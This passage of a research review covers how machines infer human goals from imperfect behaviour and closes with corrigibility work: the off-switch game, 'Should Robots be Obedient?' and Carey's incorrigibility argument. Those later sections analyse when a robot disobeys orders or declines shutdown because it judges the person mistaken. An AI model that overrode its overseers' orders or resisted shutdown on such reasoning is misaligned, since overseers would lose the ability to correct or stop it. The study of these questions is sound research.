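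Chan and colleagues found both effects in simulations. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random tasks, seven of the eight kinds were, at some strength, more informative about people's goals than optimal behaviour was, provided that the machine had the right model. They also simulated a driver changing lanes, and the machine had to infer which of four values the driver placed on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way whatever the value, and the machine typically gave the true value a probability of 25%, the same as chance. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the typical probability rose to 50%.

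When the machine assumed noisy rationality instead of the true bias, its inferences were sometimes worse than its starting beliefs. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or confused one form of short-sightedness with another. This is a good reason to model why people err, even roughly. But the researchers gave each simulated person a single bias, and real people have several at once.

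A person's biases may also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for handling mistakes assume the person's policy stays the same, and studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning.

Some designers treat bias as noise on purpose. Companies train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with one fixed β for every choice. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias such as the gambler's fallacy, and lowered β for the suspect ones to give them less weight. They tested this on simulated choices, three-quarters of which favoured the biased answer, and the resulting models preferred unbiased answers more often than models trained in the usual way.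 The method limits the damage from suspect choices, but it doesn't use them to infer what the person wanted, which is the information Chan and colleagues found so useful.

### Human models in a Minecraft assistant

Most of these studies measure errors in the inferred reward. Laidlaw and colleagues used their Minecraft building task to test how the choice of human model affects an assistant's help. A player and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the player can see the blueprint. They both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one. The assistant predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, then searches for the sequence of moves with the highest expected reward.

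Training the assistant requires a simulated player, and the researchers compared eight. Two chose moves based only on reward. One of these approximated noisy rationality, and the other planned ahead and played almost optimally. Three imitated recordings of people building alone, with an expert human helper, or both. The last three each combined one of these imitation models with planning, to favour moves that were both useful and typical of people.

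The researchers compared the models' predictions with the actions of real people building alone. Cross-entropy is the average negative log of the probability the model assigned to the action the person took, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality (approximate) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, people building alone | 2.11 | 30% |
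| Imitation, people with a helper | 2.13 | 40% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation (alone) plus planning | 2.18 | 66% |
| Imitation (with a helper) plus planning | 2.25 | 74% |
| Imitation (all recordings) plus planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual in this field, the best imitation model typically gave a person's next action a probability of about 15%, while the noisy-rationality model gave it about one in 200,000. Choosing at random among the task's more than 20,000 possible actions would have given it about one in 20,000, so the noisy-rationality model predicted people worse than chance.

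A lower β would have made the model less confident and improved its score, so the result doesn't rule out every form of noisy rationality. But it would not have added any information about which blocks people tend to place first. Players can build a house in many sensible orders, and training a simulated player on reward alone doesn't lead it to favor the order that people use.

The imitation models, by contrast, predicted single actions well but built too slowly, probably because small errors added up over a long game. Adding planning made their predictions slightly worse but brought their building speed close to that of real people.

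People's earlier actions also helped predict their next ones. Removing the best imitation model's memory of the game so far raised its cross-entropy from 1.89 to 2.13. A model with memory can learn a player's habits and skill level as the game goes on, but noisy rationality treats choices as independent, so it can't use earlier actions in this way.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated players and tested it with all of them. The assistants trained with the two reward-based players did worst overall, and those trained with imitation plus planning did best. The best predictor of people's actions was therefore not the best training partner. The comparison somewhat favours the imitation-based models, because six of the eight test players came from the same set of recordings.

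The researchers tested the assistant trained with the last model in the table with sixteen people. Each participant built the same house several times: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human. Participants rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the first assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

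The ratings show that an assistant trained with a realistic human model can help real people, but not how much of the benefit came from that model. This is because the imitation-trained assistant differed in how it learned to help, and no participant worked with an assistant trained on a reward-based player. The evidence that training on a reward-based player produces a worse assistant comes entirely from simulation.

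All the recordings came from five people, who played 18 games between them. The researchers had supplied the blueprint, so they knew what each player was trying to build and didn't have to infer goals and mistakes together. Designers can do the same wherever they can assign people realistic goals, but they can't assign people their values.

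## Models that explain why people err

Imitation models, like the ones in the Minecraft study, can predict a person's errors without explaining them. A helper often needs the explanation, because someone who has forgotten where the cup is needs different help from someone who misunderstands the joystick. Most models that supply one keep the formula for noisy rationality but change the values that go into it:

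P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action as the person sees it)

Each model gives a different reason why the person's values differ from the true ones. In every model, the machine has to learn something about the person besides their goal, and the designer has to choose in advance which kind of error to look for.

### False beliefs about the controls

Reddy and colleagues model people who misunderstand what their actions do. Such a person values an action by where they think it leads:

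value as the person sees it = average of (reward + γ × value of the next state), over the next states the person expects

One algorithm observes people doing tasks with known rewards and searches for the expectations that make their actions most probable. The machine can then help with a new task without knowing the goal, by inferring where the person expected an action to lead and taking whichever action really leads there.

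Suppose someone wrongly thinks that the joystick is reversed. When asked to fetch the cup on the left, they push right. At β = 1, a person with this belief does so with probability 0.67, compared with 0.09 for a person who understands the joystick. If the machine initially assigns a probability of 5% to the person having this belief, three such pushes raise it to 96%. The machine can then respond to a push to the right by moving the arm left.

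Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people, who each played 45 games of Lunar Lander with help and 45 without. Unassisted players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. With help, they landed successfully much more often. They also agreed more strongly that the game had carried out their intended actions, with ratings rising from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

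However, the players may not have held a false belief. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly could play the same way, and would also benefit from the assistance, which made the spacecraft 30% slower on average. Whether the cause is a false belief or slow reactions hardly matters for landing the craft, but it would matter if a machine tried to correct the belief by explaining the physics.

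The method assumes that people's beliefs stay the same. This is plausible for a sense of gravity that has persisted through some practice, but less so for the joystick, because a person who wrongly believed it was reversed would probably notice as soon as the arm moved the wrong way. If the machine kept reversing their pushes after that, the joystick really would be reversed. The method also depends on the tasks with known rewards. In a simulated grid, a program that tried to learn rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that had first learned the beliefs from such tasks.

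### Plans that stop too soon

A person who understands the controls perfectly can still err by not thinking far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who search for a plan until they reach a randomly varying limit on effort, carry out the plan they have so far, and then plan again. To infer a goal, the machine simulates many such planners, each with a possible goal and a partial plan. After each observed action, it gives more weight to the planners that would have acted the same way, and it extends a plan only when the planner reaches the end of it.

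Say someone wants to get through two locked doors. They pick up one key, walk five steps to the first door, then realise that they need a second key and turn back. If each step wastes 2 points and the person has one better option each time, noisy rationality at β = 1 treats the steps as five separate mistakes, with a combined probability of about one in 40,000. A model with replanning explains the detour with one mistake, a plan that stopped before the second door. If one plan in five is that short, the whole detour has a probability of about 20%, and the machine can still infer that the person wants to get through both doors.

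In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' experiments, this approach inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, including when people failed or backtracked. But it can't explain mistakes that a single step of planning would prevent, such as the wasted last move in Huys and colleagues' task.

### Fading memory

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu and colleagues assume that people choose well given what they remember. Their simulated people have to look at an object in a room at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, then walk to the end of the arm that has a matching object. At each step, they have a fixed probability of forgetting each sighting of the object. They form a belief from the sightings they still remember, and the action values in the formula depend on that belief.

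If a person has a 0.4 probability of forgetting a sighting at each step, they still remember it after three steps only 22% of the time. With three sightings of that age, they remember at least one 52% of the time, so it makes sense to look more than once, as the simulated people did. At a forgetting rate of 0.7, they sometimes set off and then went back to check, and at a rate of 1 they skipped the room and guessed. A machine that assumed perfect memory might misread the return trip as a change of goal.

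To estimate someone's forgetting rate, the program tracks many possible combinations of a rate and a set of surviving memories, and reweights them after each action. The average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps, although the program could not at first tell a rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6. An assistant trained with the estimate used it to choose what kind of help to give. It mostly left people with good memories alone and gave the moderately forgetful some reminders. It told the most forgetful which way to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder at once.

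The simulated people had learned to compensate for their own forgetting rate, but real people may not have. Someone who overestimates their memory would look once and walk confidently to the wrong arm. Under this model, they would look like someone with a good memory and a different goal.

### Attitudes to risk

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give robots a model of risky choice based on cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory. It changes both the rewards and the probabilities:

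perceived value of gaining R = R^a

perceived value of losing R = −λ × R^b

perceived probability = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

When a is below 1, each additional point of gain counts for less than the one before, and the same holds for losses when b is below 1. Losses count for more than gains when λ is above 1. When g is below 1, small probabilities seem larger than they are. Gains and losses have separate values of g.

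In the main experiment, people and a robot arm built towers of cups together. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. In the laboratory, people chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. Noisy rationality can't predict that most people will choose the option with the lower expected value. A robot that used the noisy rationality model reached for the cups needed for the unstable tower and got in people's way. When the robot used the risk-aware model, the ten participants finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

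The robot helped by predicting that people would choose the stable tower, and it did not have to correct them. People who made that choice gave up only 1 point on average. In a related driving study, people chose the better option 93% of the time when it was much better than the other.

That study asked 30 people whether they would stop at a yellow light. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was better on average, but most people stopped. On a logarithmic scale of prediction error, where lower is better, the risk-aware model scored −5.7 and noisy rationality −3.3. The researchers seem to have scored the models on the same choices they fitted them to. This favours the model with more parameters, so the faster work with the robot is better evidence.

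Prospect theory has to be fitted before it predicts that people will choose the stable tower. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 (a = 0.88 and g = 0.61 for gains), the unstable tower has a perceived value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so people should have gambled. Lowering a to 0.6 changes these to 4.3 and 6.0, which reverses the order. A robot therefore needs data from the people and the kind of task in question, as well as the rewards and the odds. It also can't distinguish someone who dislikes risk from someone who just likes stable towers.

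### Giving in to temptation

People may also plan one thing and do another when the moment comes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a delayed reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly later:

value now = reward / (1 + k × delay)

For example, someone values a doughnut at 5 points and a salad at 11, with k = 1. The nearest doughnut shop is three steps away. A café that sells the salad is six steps away in the other direction, and the route there passes a second doughnut shop after four steps.

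| Where the person is | Nearest doughnut shop | Second doughnut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| Outside the second shop | 0.63 | 5.00 | 3.67 |

The person sets off for a salad at the café but ends up with a doughnut from the second shop. The usual form of discounting can't produce this reversal, because it multiplies the values of both places by the same factor at every step. Someone who wanted a doughnut all along would have gone to the nearest shop, so a machine with the right model can infer from the route that the person preferred the salad when they set out.

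Some people foresee the temptation and avoid it. A seven-step route that bypasses the second shop is worth 1.38 at the start, which is still better than going to the nearest doughnut shop. A machine that assumed noisy rationality would treat the route as merely a needlessly long walk. Evans and colleagues model both kinds of people, along with people who have false beliefs. When they showed volunteers the same sorts of choices, the volunteers also explained them by systematic errors.

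One walk may not be enough to identify the error. The person might have eaten at the second shop because they didn't know about the first. The model also leaves open whether the machine should serve the preference the person had at the start or the one they had outside the shop. Kőszegi and Rabin's example of the woman in labour raises the same problem.

### People who don't yet know what they like

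None of the models above covers people who are still learning what they like. In the experiments of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a simulated person has four options, each of which gives a point with a fixed probability that the person doesn't know. In each of 50 rounds, the person asks for an option, the machine decides which one they get, and only the person sees whether it gives a point.

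A machine that assumes a person already knows their preferences can keep both of them from discovering a better option. Someone whose first choice happens to turn out well may keep asking for it, and a machine that treats these requests as informed will keep providing it. Chan and colleagues simulated five learning strategies, and four did worse with help from a machine that made this assumption than with no help.

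One of the easiest people to help followed a crude rule of asking for the same option again if it had just given a reward, and otherwise switching to another at random. Without help, this rule performs poorly in the long run because the person keeps abandoning good options. But each request reveals whether the last option gave a reward, so the machine can do the learning for the person. With help, this person lost an average of 3.5 points compared with always having the best option, while the best strategy without help lost 3.2. The loss was twice as high with a machine that assumed the person already knew their preferences.

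A rough model of how a person learns was often enough for the machine to help. A machine trained to help someone who usually picks whatever has worked best so far also improved results for the three other imperfect strategies. But some other mismatches between the assumed and actual strategies made results worse, and nobody knows which strategy is closest to what real people do. The experiments also leave out situations in which a choice changes what is possible later.

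### Options the person didn't have

Sometimes a person knows what they want and how to get it, but can't do it. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the example of someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. Their best attempt spills three-quarters of the cup. Whether that looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright depends on what else the robot thinks they could have done:

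P(demonstration | goal) = exp(β × its reward) / sum of exp(β × reward) over the demonstrations the person could have given

Suppose that each quarter of a cup spilled loses a point for someone who wants the cup upright and gains a point for someone who wants to spill it. At β = 1, a robot that starts with equal belief in the two goals will conclude:

| Spills the robot thinks were possible | Belief that the person wants the cup upright |
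|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 12% |
| 75 or 100% | 73% |
| 75% only | 50% |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this for perfectly rational people. A robot that overestimates what the person can do may become certain of the wrong goal, but a robot that underestimates this will at worst learn nothing. They therefore recommend erring towards underestimation.

The robot can't rely on the person to show everything they are capable of, because people try to give good demonstrations. If someone with a β of 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it over, the chance that they turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead generates alternatives that the person could probably have managed, by adding noise to their joystick inputs, using fewer inputs or holding the inputs steadier. Ten people tried to teach the robot three tasks that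 its controls made difficult. The robot inferred the intended rewards more accurately when it compared their demonstrations with these alternatives than when it assumed that people could have demonstrated anything. The settings that generate the alternatives may need adjusting for each new task.

### Estimating how far to trust the model

A designer who doesn't know which cause of error applies can keep the noisy-rationality model and estimate its parameter β. The estimate then measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the machine's model, whatever the reason for any mismatch.

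*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) estimates β, a person's level of rationality, by giving them practice goals. The machine knows each goal, so it can pick the β that makes the person's behaviour most probable. It fits a separate value for each kind of feedback, because steering a robot is usually harder than saying which of two paths is better. In a study with seven people and slippery controls, the fitted values helped the machine learn from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

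The estimate also affects what the machine should ask for. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were highly rational, but less informative when they were erratic. A person giving a demonstration can choose from many actions, and an erratic person will often pick one that reveals little about their goal.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone who wants the cup pushes right by mistake, and the machine initially puts the probability that they want the cup at 50%. That probability falls to 38% if the machine assumes a β of 0.25, to 12% at a β of 1, and to 2% at a β of 2. When the person pushes the correct way, a low β only makes the machine slower to become confident. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact applies to unlimited data. With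 five demonstrations, the choice of β can determine whether one mistake outweighs the other four.

A fitted β can't compensate for every bias. It improved the machine's inferences about short-sighted simulated people, but not about optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The β that best described the optimists varied between goals, so a value fitted to practice goals didn't work well for new ones.

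The same person may also fit the model at one moment and not the next. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, have the machine update its belief about β after every action:

new P(β) ∝ P(action | state, goal, β) × old P(β)

Suppose the machine's model takes it as given that the person wants the cup, and assigns a 90% probability to β = 1 and 10% to β = 0, where every action is equally likely. After three pushes to the right, the probability of β = 1 falls to 15%, and the predicted probability that the next push is to the left falls from 63% to 38%. Fisac and colleagues used this method for a flying robot that had to avoid a walking person. When the person moved in unexpected ways, the robot's predictions spread out and it left more room. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian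 Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this line of work with faster computation.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to a robot that people correct by hand. In one example, the robot considers only how far a mug should be from the table, and the person turns the mug upright. An ordinary learner treats this as information about height and infers a preference the person doesn't have. The paper's robot estimates a low β for the correction and learns much less from it, so it avoids most of this error, but it still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright.

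These methods detect behaviour that fits none of the goals on the machine's list, but not an error that looks like the pursuit of another goal on it. In the example above, suppose the machine also considers the bottle and initially gives the two goals equal probability. The same three pushes now fit the bottle so well that the probability of β = 1 rises from 90% to 97%, so the machine becomes more confident in its model even though it has inferred the wrong goal.

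Horter and colleagues, who lower β for suspect choices when training language models, avoid relying on how well the behaviour fits. Their language-model judge gives each chosen answer a bias score between 0 and 1, which sets β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (threshold − bias score)))

With k = 10 and a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.9 gives a β of 0.02, and a score of 0.1 gives a β of 0.98. Early in training, a choice's influence is roughly proportional to its β, so one sound choice can outweigh three biased ones. The score applies to the chosen answer, not the question, so someone who gives an unbiased answer to a tricky question still has full influence.

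Horter and colleagues simulated choices, most of them biased, that covered 29 kinds of bias. The resulting model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model and 1.8% for a version trained with β fixed at 1. The gains depended on how accurately the judge recognised each kind of bias. Compared with the fixed β, the score rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, and by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing.

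The judge also needs a standard for what counts as a bias, which is easier to set for a probability puzzle than for a question of taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model discount people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

### When a real preference looks like an error

A model with more ways to explain behaviour needs more evidence to choose between them. Noisy rationality has one parameter for how people choose, and Kwon and colleagues' model has six. Each version of the driving study produced a single number, the share of people who stopped, and many combinations of six parameters can reproduce it. Kwon and colleagues warn that their model may fit a small sample too closely.

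More data from the same person doesn't always help distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of interest. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β vary between states, so that a person can be skilled in one and clumsy in another. In Lerner's formula, behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward in each state, so someone who rarely picks up a glass could either not care about it or care but be bad at grasping it. Lerner proposes comparing several people who share a goal but differ in skill, and has run only preliminary tests of the idea, on simulated behaviour.

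Separating errors from preferences still requires assumptions that behaviour can't confirm, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, and a richer model can make a wrong assumption more persuasive. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot learns to keep a cup upright from a person who tilted it because they couldn't do better. Someone who tilted it by the same amount on purpose, to pour some out, would give the same demonstration, and the robot would wrongly learn to keep the cup upright for them too. A robot that assumed people could demonstrate any motion would be right about the second person but wrong about the first. One way to find out whether a tilt was deliberate is to ask the person to carry a cup level, because if they can, it probably was.

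## Whether to follow an order that may be mistaken

A machine that allows for human error will sometimes conclude that an order won't get the person what they want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) say a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. They then work out what a robot gives up by always obeying.

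### When the best robot always obeys

In their model, the person orders an action in each round, and the robot then carries out whichever action it chooses. Only the person knows the reward function, and the robot learns about it from the orders. The best possible robot considers every reward function that could explain the orders so far, including the latest one, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Milli and colleagues compare it with a blindly obedient robot and define

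autonomy advantage = expected reward of the robot's action − expected reward of the ordered action

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" defines a robot's autonomy advantage as the extra utility it is expected to gain over following every order, so a robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. The paper's central result is that the best robot always obeys if and only if the person is rational, meaning that they always order the best action.

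The proof has two parts. First, suppose the person is rational. The robot can then rule out any reward function under which one of their orders was not the best action. The latest order is best under all the reward functions that remain, so it is also best on average, and the robot obeys. Second, suppose the best robot always obeys, so its advantage is always zero. As orders accumulate, its estimate of the reward function approaches the true one, and its advantage approaches everything the person loses through mistakes. Since the advantage is always zero, the person loses nothing, so their orders must be optimal.

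Say a robot brings someone a drink every morning. They always want coffee, but 20% of the time they ask for tea by mistake. The right drink is worth 1 point and the wrong one nothing. A robot that knows the error rate but not the preference does best by bringing whichever drink the person has ordered more often. It obeys the first order, but if it hears coffee, coffee and then tea, it brings coffee. Its average advantage grows with the number of orders it has heard:

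| Orders heard | Person errs 20% of the time | Person errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A less reliable person has more to gain from a disobedient robot, but their orders are weaker evidence of what they want, so the robot takes longer to learn it. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. In the long run, their robot follows an order only when the order is right.

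The theorem depends on four premises:

- The person and the robot share one reward function.
- The person knows that reward function, which excludes people who are still finding out what they like. "Rational" also means ordering what is really best, so someone who reasons perfectly from false information doesn't qualify.
- Rounds are independent, so disobeying today can't affect what is possible tomorrow.
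- The robot's model is correct. It includes the true reward function and describes how the person makes mistakes.

The second half of the proof also assumes that the orders carry some information. Someone who chooses between coffee and tea by tossing a coin is far from rational, but a robot that starts with no information about which they prefer can never do better than obey.

### The off-switch game

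In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study the order to stop. The robot moves first. It can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and waiting. If it defers, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Only the person knows the action's value, and switching off is worth 0.

A rational person allows the action when its value is positive and stops it when its value is negative. A robot that defers to this person gets the benefit of every good action and avoids the loss from every bad one. Deferring is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

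With a fallible person, the answer depends on who is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

Deferring is better only while e is below 0.4. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the person has to be:

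| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 − e | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 − e | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 − e | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − e | never, unless e = 0 |

In this example, the robot defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is, so a robot with no uncertainty defers only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has no uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

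When a bad action would cost more than a good one would gain, the kind of mistake matters as well as the error rate. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of errors:

value of deferring = P(good) × P(person allows it if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(person allows it if bad) × average loss

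Suppose a robot can take an action that gains 1 point with probability 0.95 and loses 10 otherwise, so that acting at once is worth 0.45 points on average. A nervous supervisor stops 30% of good actions and every bad one, so deferring to them is worth 0.67. A careless supervisor approves 90% of actions, whether good or bad, so deferring to them is worth only 0.41. The robot should defer to the nervous supervisor rather than the careless one, even though the nervous supervisor is wrong more often (about 29% of the time, compared with 14%).

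The careless supervisor's decisions don't depend on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch operated this way to lightning, which gives the robot no reason to wait. They assume that real supervisors are noisily rational, and at β = 1 such a person would almost never allow the 10-point loss. The robot therefore has a strong reason to defer when the stakes are high, but only if the person can see the danger.

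Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain that its actions are good, but too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful. Suppose a good action scores 1, a bad one scores −1, and not acting scores 0. If an action is good with probability 0.95 and the person errs 20% of the time, a robot that estimates the probability at only 0.6 will defer and score 0.75 on average, when it could have scored 0.90 by acting. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

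The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given, but in Milli and colleagues' model, that uncertainty shrinks as the person gives more orders. After one order for a drink, the robot has a 20% chance of being wrong about the person's preference, the same as the person's chance of misspeaking. After three orders, the robot's average chance of being wrong has fallen to 10%, while the person's is still 20%. A robot that keeps learning from someone whose error rate stays the same will therefore eventually stop deferring to them.

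A robot may not defer even to a perfectly rational person if it knows things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves this for a version of the game in which each side sees only part of the situation. For example, a robot might know that a loud noise from an engine is harmless, while a sensible person who hears it would switch the engine off. Letting the two communicate never worsens the best result they can achieve together, but limited communication can make the robot defer less. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a machine in an assistance game will shut down when it should. These include the demanding requirements that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows everything the person has observed.

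The rule that robots defer less to less reliable people can also fail when there is a second robot. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, let two robots either act or ask for human supervision. In some cases where the robots were unsure whether their interests conflicted, one of them asked for supervision more often as the person became less rational.

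### When the robot's model is wrong

All these results describe what a robot should do if its beliefs are sound, and the main objection is that they won't be. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that such a robot follows a shutdown order only because the order is evidence about which actions are valuable. Carey uses Milli and colleagues' type of model to construct cases in which an error in the programmed reward function removes the incentive to obey. If the robot's current action is good under every reward function it considers, it has to treat an order to stop as a mistake, however many times the person repeats it.

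*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this willingness to disobey is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey does. The two positions are closer than this description suggests. Milli and colleagues think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now because their models of people are almost certain to be wrong. Carey wants a guarantee that depends on, for example, one small verified piece of software rather than a complete account of what people might want.

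Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that had to learn the weights in a reward function, which was a weighted sum of features such as the length of a journey or its price. They tested two kinds of error in the robot's set of features. A robot that was missing features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off if the robot had always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the right features, and it still reached the full autonomy advantage in the end.

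A self-driving car might model passengers as caring only about journey time. It can take routes of 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and its passenger orders the 20-minute route because it avoids the motorway. Under the car's model, the 10-minute route is best for a passenger who likes short journeys, and the 30-minute route is best for one who likes long journeys. The 20-minute route is never best, so the car will never take it, whatever it learns about the passenger's preference. A car whose model also includes motorways can explain the order and follow it. Adding the colour of the road signs would let it explain still more orders, so it would have fewer reasons to disobey. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. This is good advice, but it doesn't help with a feature that no designer has thought of.

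A changing preference causes a similar problem because the model assumes that the reward function stays the same. If the person in the earlier example orders coffee ten times and then switches permanently to tea, the robot will bring coffee for nine more mornings. The two totals are equal on the tenth morning, and the robot clearly favours tea only after that.

### How the robot makes its estimate

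A robot can also be wrong about how often people make mistakes. Whether this error affects its behaviour depends on how it estimates the reward function. The best robot starts with a prior belief about the reward function and updates it. A simpler one ignores prior beliefs and uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the reward function that makes the orders so far most probable.

Suppose 80% of customers prefer tea, and a new customer orders coffee. With even stakes, the two robots would respond as follows:

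| Error rate the robot assumes | Best robot's belief that the customer wants coffee | What the best robot brings | What the maximum-likelihood robot brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | Coffee | Coffee |
| 30% | 37% | Tea | Coffee |

Milli and colleagues prove that if the person is noisily rational, the maximum-likelihood robot takes the same actions whatever β it assumes. As in Skalse and Abate's analysis, a wrong β only rescales the estimated rewards and doesn't change how the actions rank. The best robot's actions can depend on β, because β affects how much weight it gives the orders relative to its prior belief.

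The maximum-likelihood robot also obeys the first order whenever some reward function in its model would make that order the best action. If any other robot that acts on an inferred reward function would obey the first order, this one would too.

But if customers really do misspeak 30% of the time, the coffee order is more likely than not to be a mistake, and the maximum-likelihood robot will bring most of these customers the wrong drink because it ignores prior beliefs. Its advantage is that a designer who is unsure of the error rate doesn't have to guess it.

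### Checking the model against early orders

The maximum-likelihood robot's early obedience gives it a way to check its own model. If it would refuse a first order, no reward function it knows of could make that order best. Milli and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever they are.
2. It takes each of the ten separately and works out whether it would have obeyed that order if it had been the first.
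3. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it starts to act on its own estimate. Otherwise it assumes that its model is missing something and continues to obey.

In the simulations, a robot that used this test did better than an ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The test would detect the flaw in the car that models only journey times if the passenger kept ordering the 20-minute route. But if the route that avoids the motorway took 30 minutes, ordering it would pass the test. The car would infer that the passenger likes long journeys and might later ignore a request for a short one.

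The test is also weaker when there are few options. With only two, such as carrying on and stopping, some set of weights can explain either order as long as the options differ in a feature the robot knows about. A robot can therefore pass the test on ten stop orders even if its features leave out the reason for every one of them. Having more features also makes a missing one harder to detect. In Milli and colleagues' set-up, with ten actions and ten features drawn at random, a robot that lacked one feature would almost always pass, because the other nine are enough to make any of the ten actions look best.

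The test also cannot distinguish between a feature missing from the robot's model and a careless order. Someone who orders the 20-minute route by mistake looks the same as someone who is avoiding the motorway. The robot obeys in both cases, which is the safer response if its model is wrong, but an erratic person may never get the help they could use.

A designer could also phase out obedience instead of relying on a test. Milli and colleagues show that a robot that obeys blindly in a shrinking share of rounds still eventually reaches the full autonomy advantage. This limits early mistakes, but a robot with the wrong model will still eventually act on it.

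### Robots that learn from stated preferences

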